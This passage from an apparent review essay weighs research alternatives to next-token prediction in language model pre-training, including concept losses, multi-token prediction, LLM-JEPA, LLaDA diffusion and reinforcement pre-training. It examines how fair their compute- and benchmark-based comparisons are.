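Iyer and colleagues tried this by training Llama-3-8B further on about 8,000 sentences. For each noun, they collected a set of synonyms or more general terms from a dictionary or another language model. They trained some models on copies of the sentences with these words swapped in for the noun. They trained others to maximise the average log-probability of the words in the set, which is highest when the model gives them all the same probability. The sets were loose, and in one example the synonyms for "cake" include "pie" and "cookie".

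Iyer and colleagues report that concept-trained models were consistently better than next-token ones after fine-tuning on seven classification tests, but their scores give much weaker support than that. The best models of each kind tied on hate speech at 90.5%. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, a next-token model scored 87.2%, higher than almost every concept-trained model. The leads on the other tests were about two points or less, and there were 32 concept-trained models to pick from but only eight next-token ones. The scores also varied widely, with one concept method getting between 34% and 84% on the same test depending on which sentences it had trained on.

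Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, ran a more careful version on nine base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each noun, verb or adjective, they took the model's own 100 most probable next tokens and kept those that could replace the original word. With S for the preceding text and T* for the resulting set, the loss is

$$L_{\text{concept}}=-\ln\sum_{t\in T^*}p(t\mid S)$$

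This loss depends only on the total probability the model gives to the set. If that total is 0.8, the loss is 0.22 nats however the model divides the probability among the words, so this term doesn't teach the model when people write "mother" and when they write "mom". The other tokens, about three quarters of the text, kept the ordinary loss.

After training on 2 million tokens, the models' representations agreed better with people's judgments of which sentences are similar. The models also did better on multiple-choice science questions, but no better on common sense. Random word sets of the same size did not produce these gains, so the gains depended on the words being synonyms. Perplexity over all tokens was one to two points worse than after ordinary training on the same text.

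Zhang and colleagues found that using a single concept word per passage improved the similarity scores about as much as using all of them. This suggests that the training brought out something the models had already learned, which would make sense because the synonyms came from their own predictions. The models had evidently learned a good deal from next-token training about which words are interchangeable. The researchers did not test the models' writing.

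Both experiments started from finished base models. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a concept model from scratch in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*. A "concept" in their model, ConceptLM, is the average of the vectors of four neighbouring tokens rather than a set of synonyms, and the model predicts the concept for the next four tokens. It builds each prediction by mixing entries from small learned tables, then uses the prediction to help predict the individual tokens. The total training loss still includes the next-token loss.

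With 1.5 billion parameters and 8 billion tokens of text, ConceptLM averaged 45.1% on nine tests. A standard GPT-2 model, with layers added to match ConceptLM's size, averaged 43.5%. Liu and colleagues estimate that ConceptLM needs 81% of the GPT-2 model's computation to match its performance. They credit the new objective, but most of the gain may come from the design of the network. ContextLM, a similar network that also processes groups of tokens but has no explicit concept loss, averaged 45.0%. When Liu and colleagues converted an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its average over four benchmarks rose by 0.4 points.

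### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction is the alternative that developers have adopted most widely. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gave a network several output layers, called heads, that all work from the same vector. Head i predicts the token i places ahead, and the loss adds up their errors:

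$$L_n=-\sum_t\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i(w_{t+i}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

In multi-token prediction, the heads that predict later tokens do not receive the tokens in between as input. In the path-finding task, a network at the starting point, 7, would have to predict 12 without being given the 3 before it, so it could not look up the next link. Teacherless training blocks the same shortcut, but multi-token prediction also keeps the ordinary next-token loss.

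Gloeckle and colleagues kept the comparison fair by removing one layer from the body of the network for each head they added. Multi-token prediction made small models worse at computer code and large ones better. At 13 billion parameters, the multi-token model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two programming benchmarks. At 7 billion parameters, predicting four tokens raised the MBPP score from 30.0% to 33.8% after 200 billion tokens of training. After a trillion tokens, in four passes over the data, the gain on MBPP was 2.4 points and the HumanEval score was unchanged.

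The results on ordinary language were mixed. Summaries improved, but the gain shrank with more training text. Multiple-choice scores stayed the same when the model predicted two tokens at once and fell when it predicted four. On the GSM8K word problems, the two-token model beat the next-token model after 200 billion tokens of training but trailed it after 500 billion. That early lead is of little use to a developer who trains on trillions of tokens.

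The Chinese company DeepSeek used a variant for its V3 model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), an extra module predicts one additional token, and developers can discard it after training. DeepSeek tested it on two smaller models. These are the results for the larger one, which has 229 billion parameters and trained on 540 billion tokens:

| Measure | Next token only | With one extra token |
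|---|---|---|
| Loss on varied text, in bits per byte | 0.658 | 0.657 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.5% | 53.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.5% | 66.6% |

The loss hardly changed, but most of the scores rose. The large gain on HumanEval amounts to only 15 more solutions, because the benchmark has 164 problems, and scores on MBPP hardly rose at all. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) also points out that the comparison does not account for the extra training time.

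DeepSeek suggests that the extra prediction may help a model plan. But its module is less suited to this than Gloeckle's heads, because it receives the true next token before predicting the one after. On the path task, the module would be given the 3 and could look up the 12.

The module can also speed up the finished model, which can use it to draft a token ahead and then check the draft with its ordinary prediction. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that 80% to 90% of the drafts pass, so the model writes 1.8 times as fast. A company might therefore adopt multi-token prediction even if it didn't improve quality.

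Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, compared DeepSeek's method with next-token training at four sizes, and found that it made next-token perplexity worse at all of them. Teoh traced part of the problem to the target. Let p be a head's probabilities for a token several places ahead, and q the probabilities that the same model gives that token later, when it has read everything before it. Let x be 1 for the token that actually came and 0 for all others. The error signal that the head receives is proportional to p − x, which splits into two parts:

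$$p-x=(p-q)+(q-x)$$

The part p − q pulls the head towards the model's own better-informed prediction. The part q − x is mostly noise from the writer's particular choice of word. It made up about 80% of the signal that the extra heads sent to the rest of the network. Teoh's method, Soft-MTP, removes it. These are the results at 1.2 billion parameters, after about 31.5 billion tokens:

| Measure | Next token only | Standard multi-token | Soft-MTP |
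|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average accuracy on eight tests | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| GSM8K after fine-tuning | 47.7% | 48.6% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval after fine-tuning, pass@64 | 39.0% | 40.9% | 43.9% |
| Billions of operations per training token | 8.16 | 10.28 | 10.28 |

The last row affects how to read the others, because with the same computation the next-token model could have trained on 26% more text, which might have closed the half-point gap in average accuracy. Teoh's improvement also uses next-token prediction to teach the other heads, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that next-token prediction is the wrong thing to learn.

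Extra heads have helped less when developers add them to a finished model. Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025), in *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, instead insert extra tokens called registers into the training text. At each register, the model learns to predict a token some distance ahead. The registers do not affect how the model processes ordinary tokens, so developers can leave them out after training. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B with registers on mathematics and summaries beat ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning did not improve with about twice as many passes over the data, which matched the computation used with registers, but the researchers saw some overfitting, which extra passes over a small data set can cause. They tested registers in pre-training only on images.

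### Predicting representations

LeCun wants models to predict abstract representations because they can leave out unpredictable detail. LLM-JEPA, which he, Hai Huang and Randall Balestriero introduced in 2025, applies this to language models. It needs pairs of texts with the same content, such as an English request and the database query that answers it. The network turns each text into a vector, and a predictor tries to get from one vector to the other. The loss is

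$$L=L_{\text{next token}}+\lambda\, d\big(\mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(a)),\,\mathrm{Enc}(b)\big)$$

where a and b are the two texts, d is the distance between vectors and λ sets the weight of the new term.

Most of the experiments fine-tuned existing models. On one task, turning English descriptions into search patterns, a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from about 57% to 71%. This gain is large, but the task is narrow and supplies ideal pairs, whereas ordinary web pages rarely come with a second version of the same content. Encoding the two texts separately also takes extra computation. The next-token loss is still needed, because a model that only predicts vectors cannot generate text.

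### Writing in any order

Diffusion language models do replace next-token prediction. The best-known open one is LLaDA, which Shen Nie and others presented in 2025. During training, a program picks a share t between 0 and 1 at random and hides each token of a text with that probability. The network predicts the hidden tokens from those on both sides, and the loss is

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\ln p(w_i\mid \text{visible tokens})\right]$$

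BERT was trained in a similar way, but with a fixed share of the words hidden. LLaDA's training also includes texts that are almost entirely hidden, so it can write whole answers. It starts with a blank answer, predicts every token, keeps the predictions with the highest probability and predicts the rest again. On the path task, such a model could fill in the end first and work backwards.

LLaDA changes the order of prediction much more than the target. Its loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the text, so training still rewards the model for matching what people write, including common misconceptions.

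LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. It scored about as well overall as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion. The two models learned from different text, so their scores are weak evidence about the objectives. Nie's group also trained next-token models on LLaDA's data and found similar performance for similar computation, averaged over six tasks. However, an earlier study from the same group found that diffusion needed about 16 times as much computation as next-token prediction to reach the same loss.

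Diffusion may have an advantage when text is scarce. In 2025, Mihir Prabhudesai and others found that next-token training did better when computation was limited, but that diffusion overtook it after many passes over the same text. Diffusion hides different words on each pass, so the model has new predictions to make from the same passage. LLaDA 2.0, a later version with 100 billion parameters, started from models already trained by next-token prediction, so its results can't show that diffusion would have worked as well from the beginning.

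### Rewards during pre-training

Two methods from 2025 bring reinforcement learning into pre-training by having a model reason before it predicts. In Reinforcement Pre-Training, by Qingxiu Dong and others, the model writes out its reasoning, predicts the next token and receives a reward if the prediction is correct. Like ordinary pre-training, the method needs no labels.

A reward for being right teaches something slightly different from the loss. If 90 writers in 100 put "began" and ten put "expanded", the model earns the most by always naming "began", so it has no reason to learn how common the alternative is. NVIDIA's RLP, by Ali Hatamizadeh and others, avoids this by rewarding a chain of thought c for how much it improves the probability of the actual token:

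$$r=\ln p(w_t\mid w_{<t},c)-\ln \bar p(w_t\mid w_{<t})$$

Here w_<t is the text so far, and p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that does not reason first. A thought that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4 has a reward of 1.39.

Dong's group started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already trained on written-out reasoning, and raised its accuracy on the hardest tokens in a set of mathematics problems from about 20% to 24%. RLP raised the average score of a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on mathematics and science benchmarks from 42.8% to 61.3%. In a test on a smaller model, RLP also beat continued next-token training that used about the same computation and far more text.

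This is the strongest of these results at matched computation. Still, both methods start from models already trained on next-token prediction, and a model that cannot yet write a sentence could hardly produce a useful thought. Both also keep the next token of human text as the target, so they don't address Sutton's complaint that prediction never measures what an action leads to.

### How fair the comparisons are

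| Objective | Largest comparison | Same computation? | Next-token prediction kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym sets | 8 billion parameters, already pre-trained | No, same text | On most tokens |
| ConceptLM | 8 billion, already pre-trained (1.5 billion from scratch) | By estimate, for the models trained from scratch | Yes |
| Gloeckle's heads | 13 billion, from scratch | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek's module | 229 billion, from scratch | No, same text | Yes |
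| Soft-MTP | 1.2 billion, from scratch | No, same text | Yes |
| Registers | 8 billion, already pre-trained | Yes | Yes |
| LLM-JEPA | Mostly 1 to 2 billion, already pre-trained | No | Yes |
| LLaDA | About 8 billion, from scratch | In one set of tests | No |
| Reinforcement Pre-Training | 14 billion, already post-trained | No | As the source of rewards |
| RLP | 12 billion, already pre-trained | In one test | As the source of rewards |

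Only LLaDA learned to write without next-token prediction, and in its fairest comparison it performed about as well as a model trained to predict the next token. The other methods show at most that next-token prediction leaves out something useful for a model to learn.

The choice of tasks also affects how well an objective appears to do. Multi-token prediction seems to help with code but hardly at all with multiple-choice questions. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest this may be because writing a program tests planning and picking an option doesn't. The difference also means that a researcher can make the method look good or bad by choosing the benchmark.

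Small models are a poor guide to how well a training objective will work in larger ones. Gloeckle and colleagues found that training models to predict several tokens at once helped with code only in larger models, while its advantage in copying names within children's stories disappeared once a model had 100 million parameters. A developer who tested only small models would have rejected the method for code and overrated it for copying.

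### Why leading models still predict the next token

Researchers have tried many alternatives to next-token prediction, and one that was much better and easy to use would probably have replaced it by now. Next-token prediction also takes little compute per token, because one pass over a text gives the network an error to learn from at every token. In Reinforcement Pre-Training, the network has to write several chains of reasoning for each token it learns from.

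But the fact that developers still use next-word prediction doesn't show that it is the best objective. They have spent years adapting their software, chips and training settings to it. A new objective has to outperform that tuned system, and testing one at full size costs as much as training a leading model. Few companies would take that risk for a gain of one or two points, particularly when they can get larger gains from better text or more post-training. Companies also publish little about how they train the best closed models, so outsiders cannot be sure which objectives they use.

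Many leading open models no longer use next-token prediction alone. Teoh lists DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, GLM-5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 among those that train with multi-token prediction. All of them still predict the next token. Predicting later tokens too lets a model draft several tokens ahead and generate text faster, which would be reason enough to add it.
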